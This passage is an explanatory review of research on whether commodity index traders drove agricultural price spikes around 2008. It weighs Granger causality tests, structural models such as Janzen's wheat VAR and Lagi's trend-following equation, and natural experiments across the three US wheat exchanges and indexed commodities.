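- **As a test of how efficient the market is.** If prices already reflect everything traders know, past positions cannot predict returns, whatever effect the positions had at the time.
- **As a test of forecasting.** Positions either improve the forecast or they do not, and the result has no further meaning.

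Grosche concludes that none of these allows a direct inference that index trading does or does not influence prices. *Comment of the Week* (Bellemare, 2013) includes an argument from a reader who nevertheless makes such an inference, saying that if speculators' positions do not improve price forecasts, it is reasonable to conclude that speculation does not affect prices.

Aulerich and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures prediction, but argue that it is still informative because the Masters hypothesis proposes a direct link between two particular series. They think the test should detect that link if it exists, but its ability to do so depends on how quickly prices respond.

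### Effects on the same day

Guilleminot, Ohana and Ohana (2013), in *The Interaction of Speculators and Index Investors in Agricultural Derivatives Markets*, object that Granger tests can miss effects that happen quickly. If index buying raises the price of wheat within minutes, the price has finished moving by the next day, so the buying might not predict the next day's price change. Similarly, wind moves leaves as it blows, but a Granger test of yesterday's wind and today's leaves might find nothing.

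Index traders' purchases and futures prices tend to rise in the same week, a pattern Gilbert and Pfuderer find in every grain and soybean market they examine. But the correlation does not show which causes which. When Aulerich and colleagues test whether prices predict positions, their results suggest that index traders buy more when prices rise.

Gilbert and Pfuderer try to separate the effect of index buying on prices from the effect of prices on index buying. They predict each week's index buying from information available the week before, such as earlier returns and the expected volatility of US shares, and check whether prices rose more in weeks when the predicted buying was high. This week's price cannot have caused a prediction made last week. They find an effect in soybeans, soybean oil and Kansas City wheat, but not in soybean meal, corn or Chicago wheat. If index buying had no effect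 and the six tests were independent, they put the chance of three such results at less than 1%. The tests are not fully independent, because processors crush soybeans to make the oil, so the two prices move together.

This method has its own weakness. If traders could predict the index buying a week ahead, they should have bought first and raised the price then, so it should not have risen again in the week of the index buying. A positive result therefore suggests either that traders were slow to use available information or that something else, such as investors' general willingness to take risks, affected both buying and prices. Gilbert and Pfuderer's statistical check did not detect a common cause of this kind, but such checks can miss one.

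Guilleminot and colleagues used 352 weekly reports from January 2006 to September 2012. As a stand-in for index traders' buying in the market they were testing, they used index traders' buying in other markets. Bad weather for soybeans should not make funds buy cattle, so this method reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of crop news for the effect of index traders. They found the largest effect in soybeans and related products, especially when credit was tight and financial markets were under stress, and little effect in livestock.

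The livestock result fits poorly with a simple version of the Masters hypothesis, because index traders had a larger share of the market in hogs than in soybeans. From 2006 to 2009 their net holdings averaged 42% to 48% of open contracts in hogs and 29% to 33% in soybeans, according to Aulerich and colleagues. Guilleminot and colleagues suggest that index traders' effect on prices depends on whether other speculators buy at the same time. Other speculators did so in soybeans but not in livestock. If the suggestion is right, they may have caused part of the effect that Guilleminot and colleagues measured.

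Aulerich and colleagues also looked for same-day effects, but only during rolls. Of 48 correlations between index traders' position changes and same-day returns, three were significant. This is good evidence that rolling did not move prices much. It does not show whether new money did, because other traders expect rolls and know that they bring no information about the harvest.

### Prices that already reflect the buying

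If index buying affects prices only on the same day, past buying should still predict later price changes as long as heavy buying tends to persist. Guilleminot and colleagues found that a week of heavy index buying tended to be followed by more heavy buying for up to four months. Suppose a typical week's buying raises the price by 20 basis points in the same week, and 30% as much buying follows the week after. Last week's buying would then predict a further rise of 6 basis points this week, even though no purchase has a delayed effect.

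But other traders could notice the pattern and buy ahead of the second wave. The price would then rise by the full 26 basis points in the first week, leaving no later rise for a Granger test to detect. So the better other traders anticipate index traders, the less the test can reveal about index traders' effect on prices.

Aulerich and colleagues reply that this objection does not apply to their data. The regulator never published daily index positions, and it released even the weekly totals on a Friday for the Tuesday before, so traders could not have acted on the figures at the time. Gilbert and Pfuderer answer that prices respond to orders when they reach the market, not to reports of them days later. A trader who sees heavy buying of wheat can raise the price without knowing that the buyer is an index fund.

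Both points have some merit. Because the data were secret, traders are less likely to have anticipated each day's index purchases, but secrecy would not have prevented an immediate response to the purchases themselves.

### Causes left out of the equation

One series can predict another without causing it if a third factor affects both. CAIA, an association of investment analysts, gives the example of a virus that causes a cough and then a rash. The cough predicts the rash, but treating the cough would not prevent it. Similarly, if the dollar fell, funds might buy commodities on the first day and foreign grain buyers might raise their bids over the next week. The funds' positions would then predict the rise in grain prices without causing it.

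An omitted factor can also hide a real effect. If funds tended to buy just before good harvest news, the news would lower prices while the funds' purchases raised them, and the test might find no effect. The usual equation contains only past returns and positions, so it does not separate the two influences.

Adding variables helps only if researchers know which ones matter. Grosche (2012), in *Limitations of Granger Causality Analysis to assess the price effects*, points out that the regulator's reports show a bank hedging its index swaps, but not why the bank's clients wanted the swaps. The clients may have wanted to spread their risks or may have expected wheat to rise. In the second case, their forecasts influence both the positions and, through other traders who share them, the price.

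Results can also depend on the form of the equation. Grosche suggests that index holdings might affect prices only after passing some threshold, which a test of daily changes could miss. Pradkhan, in *Financial activity in agricultural futures markets*, tested whether positions predict unusually large or small returns as well as average ones, and found effects in cocoa, coffee, corn, sugar and Chicago wheat. Index traders could therefore affect the size of price swings even in a market where they do not affect the average return.

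### The dispute over the OECD study

Irwin and Sanders (2010) ran Granger tests for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in *The Impact of Index and Swap Funds on Commodity Futures Markets* and concluded that index funds did not cause a bubble in agricultural futures prices. Within days, Better Markets, a nonprofit that researches financial markets, published a rebuttal by Frenk (2010). *Review of Irwin and Sanders 2010 OECD Reports* argued that readers could disregard the study.

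Both sides had connections readers may want to know about. A month later, Frenk and Masters signed a letter to the *Economist* together. Irwin is also a co-author of the Aulerich paper, which states that at least one of its authors disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship.

Frenk first objects that commodity prices are too volatile for Granger tests to work. He quotes Irwin and Sanders's warning that their tests "may lack statistical power" for this reason, and cites research suggesting that price series like these violate the test's mathematical assumptions. Volatility makes the estimates less precise, by an amount that can be calculated, but it does not by itself make a test invalid.

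Frenk also objects to the time lag. Irwin and Sanders mostly tested whether positions in one week predicted prices in the next, using 186 weeks of data. Frenk thinks herd-like buying would take several weeks or more to build up. Longer lags are worth testing, but they give researchers more chances to find a lag that appears to predict prices only by chance. Guilleminot and colleagues raise this problem about a study of oil that used 13 weeks of accumulated index buying.

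His third objection is that anyone can see the relationship in a chart. Charts of index investment and prices from 2007 and 2008 do show them rising together. Irwin replies with a longer chart, which shows that index traders built up most of their wheat position between January 2004 and May 2006, when the price of wheat hardly changed.

The yearly averages in the large trader data support him:

| Year | Chicago wheat contracts held by index traders |
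|---|---|
| 2003 | 25,702 |
| 2004 | 56,682 |
| 2005 | 134,408 |
| 2006 | 195,194 |
| 2007 | 185,341 |
| 2008 | 165,968 |

Index traders were reducing the number of wheat contracts they held while the price of wheat more than doubled between early 2006 and early 2008. The dollar value of their holdings, which Masters and White used for their totals, still grew. If index buying drove a bubble, either its effect was delayed by about two years or some other class of trader kept pushing the price up after index traders stopped adding contracts. The fall in contracts is stronger evidence against a large, direct effect on wheat than most of the regressions, and it requires no statistical test. It does not rule out a smaller effect, since the price in 2005 might have been even lower without the index buying.

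### How large an effect could the test miss?

Frenk's point about volatility concerns statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Assume that a crop's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2% and that a researcher has 1,147 days of data. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into the estimate, is

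2% ÷ √1,147 ≈ 0.06%

The standard error is about 6 basis points for each standard deviation of index buying, and would be about 5 with 1,447 days. An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 17 basis points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the true effect were 6 basis points, the test would detect it about one time in six.

A push of 6 basis points (0.06%) a day would double a price over 1,147 days. If index traders bought the same number of contracts every day, *X* would never change. Their whole effect would then be part of the intercept α, and the regression could not separate it from any other steady trend.

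Actual index buying was uneven, though, which makes a hidden doubling much harder to believe. Index traders' corn holdings grew from at most 50,000 contracts at the end of 2003 to more than 425,000 in July 2006. The average increase was about 600 contracts a day, while the standard deviation of the daily change was 2,760. If the effect is proportional and 600 contracts raise the price by 6 basis points, 2,760 would raise it by about 28. The test would almost certainly detect an effect that large if it came the next day.

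The test would probably miss an effect of 6 basis points per standard deviation, which would have raised the price of corn by 8% or 9% over the whole period of buying. It could miss a steady doubling of the price only if prices responded to buying on the same day, or responded to the long-term trend in buying but not to its daily ups and downs.

Researchers can also gain precision by combining markets. If the 12 markets were independent and index buying had the same effect in each, pooling them would divide the standard error by √12, from 6 basis points to about 2. Independence is unrealistic, though, because wheat, corn and soybean prices often respond to the same weather report.

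Aulerich and colleagues estimated the 12 equations together instead of assuming independence, and used the correlations between markets to filter out shared news. Their p-values from testing each market alone imply standard errors of 5 to 6 basis points for the main grains and soybeans, close to the figure in the example. Joint estimation reduced these to between 2 and 3 basis points.

For corn, the joint results give a 95% range from about −7 to +2 basis points per standard deviation of buying. At the top of that range, all the contracts index traders added from 2004 to mid-2006 would have raised the price by about 3%. So if the effect came a day later and was proportional to the buying, the results rule out a large corn bubble caused by index traders, though not one that formed through same-day effects.

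### Comparing markets instead of days

Irwin's main reply to the power objection is a test that compares markets with each other rather than following one market over time. For each period, he and Sanders checked whether prices rose more in those of the 12 markets where index traders held a larger share of long positions. They then averaged the results over 156 weeks, 35 months or 11 quarters between 2006 and 2008.

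Markets with more index trading had higher returns in the third quarter of 2008 but lower returns in the second quarter of 2007. The average relationship was slightly negative over all three lengths of time and never significant. A later version used better quarterly data for 19 markets, including energy and metals, and allowed for effects within the same quarter. It also found no significant relationship. Irwin describes those findings as the strongest evidence to date against the Masters hypothesis.

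The later test is less open to the objection about wind and leaves than the daily regressions are, because it includes effects within the same quarter. It should also detect effects that take weeks to build up, which Frenk said the one-week lag would miss. But because the test compares markets, it would not detect an effect if index money raised all commodity prices by a similar amount, as it might when funds buy a whole basket at once.

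## Structural models: one spike, two opposite answers

Granger tests can show whether traders' positions help to forecast prices, but not how much of a particular price rise the traders caused. A structural model estimates this by splitting price movements into named causes and assuming how each cause acts. Two such models gave opposite answers for the food price spike of 2008. *Deconstructing Wheat Price Spikes* (Janzen, Carter and colleagues, 2014) estimated that US wheat would have been only 1% cheaper at its peak without index traders. Lagi and colleagues concluded that speculation caused the whole peak in food prices above a slow upward trend, which had a different cause. Neither model used data on what traders bought or sold.

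### How the method splits a surprise

Janzen and colleagues used a structural vector autoregression, a set of linked equations in which the past values of several series help to forecast each one. They ran it separately for wheat futures in Chicago, Kansas City and Minneapolis, with monthly data from January 1991 to December 2011 on four series:

- world economic activity, measured by ocean freight rates
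- the price of crude oil
- the spread, meaning the price of a later wheat contract minus the price of the one nearest delivery
- the price of the wheat contract nearest delivery

Each equation forecasts one of the four series from the previous three months of all four, plus the time of year and a long-term trend. The surprise is the difference between the forecast and the actual value. If the equation forecasts $6.00 for wheat and the price turns out to be $6.60, the surprise is 10%.

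Surprises in different series often arrive together. If wheat and oil both cost more than forecast in the same month, the cause could lie in either market or in something that affects both. The researcher assumes that a few unseen shocks, uncorrelated with one another, lie behind all the surprises. For wheat,

surprise in wheat price = *d*₁ × world economy shock + *d*₂ × common movement shock + *d*₃ × storage demand shock + *d*₄ × current supply and demand shock

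Once the researcher knows the weights *d*₁ to *d*₄, they can set one shock to zero in every month and recalculate the price to estimate what wheat would have cost without that cause.

The data alone do not determine the weights. In an invented example with only two series, monthly surprises in oil and wheat are equally large on average and have a correlation of 0.5. One researcher assumes that oil can affect wheat within the month, but that wheat affects oil only a month later. A 10% surprise in oil then goes with a 5% rise in wheat on average, and oil accounts for 25% (0.5²) of the variance of the wheat surprises. Another researcher assumes that wheat can affect oil within the month, but that oil affects wheat only a month later. Oil then accounts for none of that variance. Both versions fit the data equally well, because the data contain only the correlation.

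The order is therefore an identifying assumption, which a causal estimate needs but the data cannot test. With four series, 12 numbers describe how each series affects the other three within a month, but the surprises provide only six correlations. Janzen and colleagues set five of the 12 to zero. They assume that events in the wheat market take at least a month to affect oil prices or the world economy, and that oil shocks take at least a month to affect the world economy. This is plausible for the world economy, which reacts slowly.

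That leaves seven unknowns and only six correlations to estimate them from. Comparing calm and volatile periods provides the missing information. Wheat prices react more strongly when stocks are low, so Janzen and colleagues separated the crop years in which the US Department of Agriculture expected stocks to be below 20% of a year's use. If harvest shocks triple in size in those years and storage shocks only double, the surprises will look more like the ones a poor harvest causes. The size of that change helps them estimate how strongly each shock affects the price and the spread.

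The spread helps distinguish a shortage now from fear of a shortage later. A poor harvest raises today's price more than the price for delivery next year, so the spread falls. When merchants expect next year's crop to fail, they store wheat, and both today's price and the spread rise. Janzen and colleagues call this precautionary demand. They would have preferred data on the world's wheat stocks, but no monthly figures exist.

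### How index traders enter the wheat model

Public reports on index traders' positions start too late for a model that begins in 1991, so Janzen and colleagues infer index trading from its expected effect. Index traders buy a basket of commodities in which oil has a large weight, so if their buying moves prices, wheat should rise and fall with oil. When an oil price surprise that the world economy does not explain affects wheat prices, the model attributes that effect to index trading.

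Janzen and colleagues say this ordering gives an index-trader effect the best chance to appear. The model assumes that wheat prices cannot affect oil prices within the month, so it attributes the whole same-month link between them to the common movement shock. Part of that link must have other causes, such as fuel and fertiliser costs, so the method could overstate the effect of index traders. Replacing oil with the S&P-GSCI commodity index gave similar results.

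The table shows how much lower the wheat price would have been in February 2008 without each kind of shock. Janzen and colleagues report differences in logarithms and call them per cent. Log differences and percentages are almost the same for small changes but not for large ones, so the table gives ordinary percentages, with the published figures in brackets.

| Shock removed | Chicago | Kansas City | Minneapolis |
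|---|---|---|---|
| Current supply and demand | 41% (53) | 33% (40) | 46% (62) |
| Precautionary demand | 10% (11) | 18% (20) | 30% (36) |
| Common movement, including index trading | 1% (1) | 1% (1) | 1% (1) |

Shocks to the world economy account for another 9% to 11%. Chicago wheat reached $13.35 a bushel on 27 February 2008. Applying the estimates to that price gives $13.22 without index traders and $7.86 without the shocks to current supply and demand.

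Index trading had a larger effect at other times. Its largest effect between 2006 and 2011 was to raise the wheat price by 5% to 8%, or at most 67 cents a bushel. By comparison, the monthly average price in Chicago rose by about $8 from its low in 2005 to its high in 2008. Janzen and colleagues conclude that restricting index trading would probably not prevent future spikes.

Some of the shocks match known events. Shocks to current supply and demand peaked in September 2007, during a second year of drought in Australia, and precautionary demand drove much of the rise after that. The financial crisis of autumn 2008 matches less closely, because in the model it affected wheat through the world economy only in January 2009.

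### What the 1% could leave out

The common movement shock captures index buying only if that buying moves the oil price. If pension funds pushed up wheat prices by 10% without affecting the much larger oil market, the model would attribute the 10% to precautionary demand or to current supply and demand. Using the S&P-GSCI instead of the oil price hardly helps, because energy dominates that index.

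Any effect of index trading is more likely to have been counted as precautionary demand. Under the storage relation, index traders who raise futures prices give elevators a reason to store grain, which raises both the spot price and the spread. Merchants who fear a bad harvest produce the same pattern. However, precautionary demand had its largest effect in Minneapolis, whose wheat was not in the main indexes, which makes this explanation less likely.

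The common movement shock also had its earliest and strongest effect in Minneapolis. If index traders were responsible, Janzen and colleagues expected that effect to be in Chicago, where those traders were most active. The shock may reflect something other than index trading, in which case even 5% to 8% would be too high. But wheat buyers can switch between exchanges to some extent, so a price rise in Chicago could have spread to Minneapolis.

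Another weakness is that the weights stay the same for all 21 years, although index trading was important for only about the last eight. If oil and wheat had no link before 2004 and a strong one afterwards, the estimate would average the two periods and show about 40% of the later strength. Correcting for that would raise the 1% to just under 3%, and the maximum from 5–8% to 13–21%. Even in this case, which is close to the worst, index traders would have played a small part in the February 2008 peak.

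Because of the order of the shocks, the model attributes joint movements to the world economy first, then to index traders, and then to the wheat market. If money flowed into commodity funds in the same months that freight rates rose, the model would attribute this to the world economy. Janzen and colleagues estimate that the world economy raised wheat prices by 20% to 30% between 2003 and 2008, but index traders could have caused some of that increase.

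Three of the economists also applied the method to cotton, a harder case because its price rose and fell in 2007 and 2008 although stocks were high. *Commodity Price Comovement* (Janzen and Smith, 2012) attributes the spike to higher demand for stocks of cotton, though it also reports record correlations with other commodities, which suggest that index money was moving the market. The storage relation also predicts high stocks and strong storage demand if index traders raise futures prices, so the finding does not establish why merchants wanted more cotton.

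A later version, *Commodity Price Comovement and Financial Speculation* (Janzen, Smith and Carter, 2018), explains that price movement in common with other commodities is necessary but not sufficient evidence for an effect of speculation. Failing to find it is therefore evidence against an effect from index traders, though finding it would not have proved one. This reasoning applies to buying that affects the whole basket at once. Buying that affects one crop more than the others may not necessarily produce this common movement.

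### A model built on trend following

Lagi and colleagues began from traders' behaviour. Their model explains the FAO Food Price Index. The change in the index from one month to the next is

*P*(*t*+1) − *P*(*t*) = −*k*₁[*P*(*t*) − *E*(*t*)] + *k*₂[*P*(*t*) − *P*(*t*−1)] + *k*₃[*S*(*t*) − *S*(*t*−1)] + *k*₄[*B*(*t*) − *B*(*t*−1)]

*P* is the food index and *E* is the equilibrium price, the level that supply and demand would justify. *S* is the S&P 500 index of US shares, and *B* is a series for ten-year US Treasury notes. The first term pulls the price back towards equilibrium. The second adds the effect of trend followers. The last two represent investors moving money between commodities, shares and bonds.

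Lagi and colleagues fitted the model's four constants to the food index twice, first with data up to March 2011 and then with data up to January 2012.

| Constant | What it measures | Fit to March 2011 | Fit to January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ | Pull towards equilibrium | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| *k*₂ | Trend following | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| *k*₃ | Response to share prices | −0.095 | −0.085 |
| *k*₄ | Response to bonds | −67.9 | −48.2 |

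The model includes no speculation until May 2007, a date "chosen for best fit". Lagi and colleagues argue that investors moved into commodities when the US mortgage market collapsed. Index traders had built up most of their wheat position by May 2006, so the 2007 start date does not match the Masters hypothesis well.

The equilibrium price depends only on the growing use of corn to make ethanol, which went from 6% to 40% of the US crop in about ten years. Lagi and colleagues dismissed each of the other usual explanations because its effect was too small or came at the wrong time. For example, wheat farmers' costs rose by $1.26 a bushel between 2004 and 2008, while the price they received rose by $4.42. China and India together exported 5 million tonnes less grain in 2010 than in 2004, but ethanol plants used 95 million tonnes more corn.

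They argue that ethanol raised food prices, pointing out that prices and the amount of corn used for ethanol rose along almost the same curve from 1999 to 2010, with a correlation of 0.98. They left out the 2007–08 peak when fitting the curve to food prices. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two series that rise faster and faster over the same 11 years will be highly correlated.

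The two groups disagree about the Australian drought. Lagi and colleagues point out that Australia grew only about 1.8% of the world's grain in 2010, and that the world's grain harvest increased in 2007. Janzen and colleagues note that Australia's wheat crop that year was about a third below normal. Australia is also a major exporter, and only about a fifth of the wheat the world consumes is traded between countries, so a shortfall there removes a larger share of exports than of world production. The drought may not explain the whole spike, but its effect on wheat was probably too large to leave out of the equilibrium price.

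### The swings that follow from the constants

The fitted constants have a consequence that a small example shows. Suppose that the equilibrium price is fixed at 150, that shares and bonds do not change, and that something raises the food index from 150 to 160. The next month's change is

−0.098 × (160 − 150) + 1.29 × (160 − 150) = −0.98 + 12.9 = 11.9

so the index goes to 171.9. Trend followers then respond to a rise of 11.9 points, and the index goes to 185.1. The same calculation for later months gives this path:

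| Months after the start | Food index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 160 |
| 4 | 199 |
| 8 | 229 |
| 12 | 143 |
| 15 | −19 |

An initial rise of 10 points grows to 79 points by the eighth month. The index then falls past the equilibrium price and below zero, which is impossible for a price. A smaller initial rise would produce the same result, but later.

The general solution is a wave around the equilibrium price. Its height multiplies each month by

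√*k*₂ = √1.29 ≈ 1.136

or about 14% growth a month. The length of a full cycle is 2π ÷ θ, where

cos θ = (1 + *k*₂ − *k*₁) ÷ (2√*k*₂) = 2.192 ÷ 2.272 ≈ 0.965

This makes θ about 0.265 and the cycle about 24 months long. Lagi and colleagues give 23.6 months and see the half-cycle of just under a year as a sign that bubbles follow the yearly schedule of farming and futures contracts.

The most important value is *k*₂. If it is below 1, each wave is smaller than the last and the price settles down, but if it is above 1, the waves grow. At 1.29, the swings would become about 20 times as large over one full cycle. Lagi and colleagues acknowledge that their constants lie in the unstable range. They also show that a little trend following can make the price steadier in some markets, so the effect of trend followers as a class depends on the size of the class.

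Food prices did not swing 20 times as widely in the second bubble as in the first, and the two peaks came about three years apart instead of two. With these constants and a smooth equilibrium price, only the terms for shares and bonds can account for the difference. A 100-point fall in the S&P 500, for instance, adds 9.5 points to the food index the next month, which would have cushioned the crash of late 2008. Lagi and colleagues confirm that shares are key to the fit.

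The conclusion that speculation caused both peaks therefore depends heavily on the form of the equation. The model turns any rise into a bubble, whether it began with a failed harvest, an export ban or a large order. Without the trend followers there would be no bubble, so by the counterfactual definition they caused almost all of it. That conclusion would be fair if trend followers were strong enough to push the price up by 1.29 points for every point it rose the month before. The evidence that they were is the model's fit to the price data.

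### What a close fit can show

The model fits food prices closely. Lagi and colleagues report a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰ that chance alone would produce the fit, but their test only rules out the possibility that the model and food prices are unrelated. A rival model that also followed the two peaks would do about as well.

The wheat model of Janzen and colleagues fits better. Its four shocks and the trend add up exactly to the wheat price in every month, because the fourth shock includes whatever the other three leave unexplained. Both models can match the price record, so we cannot tell from the fit which one has the causes right.

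The number of adjustable parameters also matters. Lagi and colleagues emphasise that they fitted only four constants, but the start date and the two numbers that define the ethanol curve bring the total to seven. The main shape to explain, two peaks with a valley between them, can be described with only six numbers, three heights and three dates. They did find that neither speculation alone nor ethanol alone could fit the record, and that a model in which changes in grain stocks drive prices put the peaks several years too early. None of these alternatives allowed for sudden fears of a shortage, which Janzen and colleagues found important in early 2008.

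A better test is whether the model matches data it was not fitted to. *UPDATE February 2012 — The Food Crises* (Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues, 2012) kept the constants from the fit to March 2011 and extended the curve to January 2012. Both food prices and the curve turned down during those ten months. This is better evidence than the original fit, but it covers only one turning point, and a model with a 24-month cycle has to turn down at some stage after a peak. The curve also used the actual share and bond prices for those months, which nobody would have known in advance. Five of the ten months had already passed when Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues (2011) published the first fit in September 2011.

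The update also forecast another speculative bubble within a year, which would take prices above the peaks of 2008 and 2011 by the beginning of 2013. Instead, the food index stayed below its 2011 peak until early 2022. Lagi and colleagues had said that new policies could prevent the bubble, and the US tax credit for ethanol had expired at the end of 2011. But they had doubted that its expiry would be enough, and they expected the bubble whether or not ethanol production kept growing. The comparison with the data in their 2015 article ends in January 2012.

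Position data would offer a further test. The model implies that speculators' holdings rise and fall with the price, because trend followers buy a fixed number of contracts for each point the index rises and sell the same number for each point it falls. But index traders in Chicago wheat reduced their holdings between 2006 and 2008 while the price rose. Other speculators may have traded as the model implies, but Lagi and colleagues did not check. In their 2012 update, they instead inferred from the model's good fit that the amount of speculative money stayed about the same from 2007 to 2011.

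This also leaves it unclear which class of traders is responsible under the model. Lagi and colleagues describe index funds as the dominant form of speculation in commodities and blame the deregulation that allowed them to grow. But the equation describes trend followers, and index funds trade by a formula that ignores trends. Even if the model were right about the cause of the peaks, a limit on index funds might do little to prevent the next peak.

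### A wheat model without financial traders

*Understanding the role of supply and demand factors in the global wheat market* (Valenti, Bertoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent structural model, which covers the whole world. It uses yearly data from 1960 to 2022 on wheat production, changes in stocks, industrial production, fertiliser prices and the price of wheat. The researchers used a Bayesian method. They began with a range of plausible values for quantities such as the price elasticity of demand and used the data to narrow it, rather than relying only on the assumption that certain effects are zero.

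Valenti and colleagues found that shocks to consumption demand explain about 70% of the variation in wheat prices and shocks to supply about 20%. During the food crisis of 2006 to 2008, consumption demand raised the price by 41%, supply problems by 13%, economic growth by 7% and demand for stocks by 5%. They take the 5% figure as a sign that speculation was not a main cause.

The model contains no data on futures trading, so it counts financial speculation as speculation only if it leads someone to store wheat. A typical storage shock raises stocks by about 2% of a year's production and the price by about 5%, and both effects disappear within a year. The model can detect hoarding, since it attributes 10 percentage points of the 61% price rise of 1973 to hoarding. Its estimate of 5% for storage demand in 2006 to 2008 is therefore reasonable evidence that such demand did not cause most of the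 rise.

But yearly averages hide short bubbles. If index traders raised the price by 20% for three months, the yearly average would rise by only 5%. Grain that merchants stored and sold again within the year would not appear in the figures.

The model could also count speculation as consumption demand. Suppose index traders push up the price of wheat, and consumers keep buying almost as much because they have to eat. In the model, consumers pay more only if they want more wheat, so it records an increase in consumption demand. The same would happen if buyers mistook the higher price for a sign of strong demand, as in Sockin and Xiong's model.

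The size of the consumption shocks suggests that they may reflect more than a desire to consume more wheat. A typical shock raises the price by 16%, while stocks fall by 1% of production and the harvest hardly changes. With the estimated elasticity of −0.41, this would require buyers to want about 8% more wheat at the old price. Valenti and colleagues mention changes in diet and in the use of wheat as animal feed, but 8% in a year is a lot for a staple food. Panic buying by importing countries could produce the same result, so the excess does not necessarily have a financial cause.

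The 2010 price rise also casts doubt on the categories. Most accounts attribute it to the drought in Russia and eastern Europe, which should count as a supply shock, but the model assigns only 5 of the 33 percentage points to supply and 28 to demand. Valenti and colleagues accept that the model may not fully capture what happened that year.

### The assumptions behind the two answers

The models' data differ less than their assumptions about how prices normally move and how to classify unexplained movements.

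| | Janzen and colleagues | Lagi and colleagues | Valenti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price explained | US wheat, monthly | World food index, monthly | World wheat, yearly |
| Sign of speculation | Wheat moves with oil for no economic reason | Prices keep moving in the same direction | Stocks and prices rise together |
| Price without speculation | Can jump with harvests and fears of shortage | Follows a smooth curve | Can jump with harvests and demand |
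| Main category for unexplained rises | Current supply and demand | Speculation | Consumption demand |
| Role of speculation in 2008 | 1% of the price | The whole peak above the trend | At most 5%, through storage |

If a drought made food 20% more expensive for six months while index traders did nothing unusual, Janzen and colleagues would attribute the rise to supply. Lagi and colleagues would have to attribute it to speculation, because the equilibrium price in their model depends only on ethanol and would not move. If instead there were no drought and index traders raised the price of wheat by 20% without affecting oil, Lagi and colleagues would be right to blame speculation, and Janzen and colleagues would wrongly blame the wheat market.

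The wheat model is still the more informative of the two, because it could have given a different answer. If index money had raised oil and wheat prices together in early 2008, the estimate would have been well above 1%. The result is good evidence against a bubble across the whole commodity basket, but weaker evidence against one confined to wheat. Lagi and colleagues' model could hardly have found a small role for speculation, since it has almost no other way to produce a sudden peak. It shows that enough trend followers could have caused a spike of this shape, but not that there were enough of them to do so.

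## Natural experiments: outside changes in who traded

The structural models relied on assumptions about which price movements speculators caused. Researchers can make weaker assumptions when traders buy or sell for a reason unrelated to the harvest. Economists call this a natural experiment.

If funds buy wheat on the day of a bad crop report and the price rises, the report could explain both. But suppose an index publisher raises wheat's weight from 3% to 4%, using a formula based on old production figures. Every fund that follows the index has to buy wheat, regardless of the latest crop news. If the price tends to rise more on such days than on others, the buying is probably the reason.

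This reasoning assumes that the timing of the purchases does not depend on news or on the price itself. It also assumes that the comparison days or markets show what would have happened without the purchases. They do not if the buying affected them too, a problem statisticians call interference. Traders who know about the purchases in advance may also push the price up early, so a study of only the day of the purchases would miss part of the effect.

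### Three wheat exchanges

The United States has three wheat futures markets, and index traders were much more active in some than in others. Janzen and colleagues describe the markets as a laboratory for studying price swings.

| Exchange | Wheat | Index traders' share of long positions, 2006–2011 | Peak price, February 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Soft red winter, no protein requirement | 35–50% | $13.35 |
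| Kansas City | Hard red winter, 11% protein | 15–35% | $13.70 |
| Minneapolis | Hard red spring, 13.5% protein | Very little; outside the main indexes | $24.00 |

Masters and White put the Chicago share higher, at about 66% in early 2008, but the order of the exchanges is the same. If index traders had raised each price in proportion to their share of the market, Chicago wheat should have spiked the most. Instead, Minneapolis wheat tripled from about $8 a bushel and peaked more than $10 above Chicago wheat.

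Buyers can switch between types of wheat, which weakens the comparison. If index traders had added $2 to the Chicago price, and buyers switching to Minneapolis wheat had added $2 to its price, the comparison would show no effect even though both prices were $2 too high.

But switching does not easily explain why the price rose so much further in Minneapolis than in Chicago. A shortage of high-protein wheat is a more likely reason, since the price gap between the exchanges depends on how much of it is available. Minneapolis is also a smaller market, so other speculators could have moved the price there with smaller orders. Chicago's trading volume was 5.7 times as large in 2004 and 13.4 times as large in 2011.

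The three exchanges therefore provide good evidence that wheat can triple in price with almost no index trading in its own market. They provide much less evidence about the part of the rise that all three shared.

### Commodities inside and outside the indexes

Tang and Xiong (2012), in *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities*, made a similar comparison across 28 commodities with US futures markets. Nine were in neither of the two main indexes, including Minneapolis wheat, rice and oats. Index investors usually move money into or out of the whole basket at once, so Tang and Xiong expected the prices of indexed commodities to start moving together. They measured how closely each non-energy commodity followed oil, which has the largest weight in the S&P-GSCI:

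link with oil in year *t* = level before 2004 + β₁ × (*t* − 2004) + β₂ × (*t* − 2004) × *I*

*I* is 1 for a commodity in either index and 0 for the rest. β₁ is the yearly increase that all the commodities shared after 2004, and β₂ is the extra increase for indexed commodities. Anything that tied every commodity more closely to oil by the same amount affects only β₁.

With daily prices from 1998 to August 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis, β₁ was 0.04 and β₂ was 0.02. At those rates, the correlation with oil would rise by 0.28 between 2004 and 2011 for commodities outside the indexes and by 0.42 for those in them. With data up to July 2011, β₁ was 0.03 and β₂ was still 0.02, which gives increases of 0.21 and 0.35.

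The method assumes that prices of indexed and non-indexed commodities would have followed the same trend without index money. This may not hold, because index publishers choose commodities that are produced and traded in large amounts worldwide, and demand from China might affect these more. Tang and Xiong checked by measuring how closely each commodity followed shares in emerging economies. The link grew after 2004, but no faster for indexed commodities than for the others. They also found that wheat, corn and cotton futures in China had no boom and bust around 2008, although US prices did. Growing use of biofuel could tie corn prices to oil prices, but it is unlikely to do the same for cotton or coffee.

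Interference probably makes the estimate too low. If index buying raises the price of corn, some farmers will plant corn instead of oats, and the price of oats will rise too.

The study shows that prices moved more closely together, not that they were higher. If index investors bought on days when oil rose and sold on days when it fell, wheat would follow oil up and down but could cost the same on average over the year. The extra movement can still hurt people who buy or sell grain. Indexed commodities became more volatile than non-indexed ones in 2008, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Tang and Xiong removed the influence of oil and the wider economy. They warn against reading too much into their findings, because index investors may also have made it cheaper for farmers to hedge.

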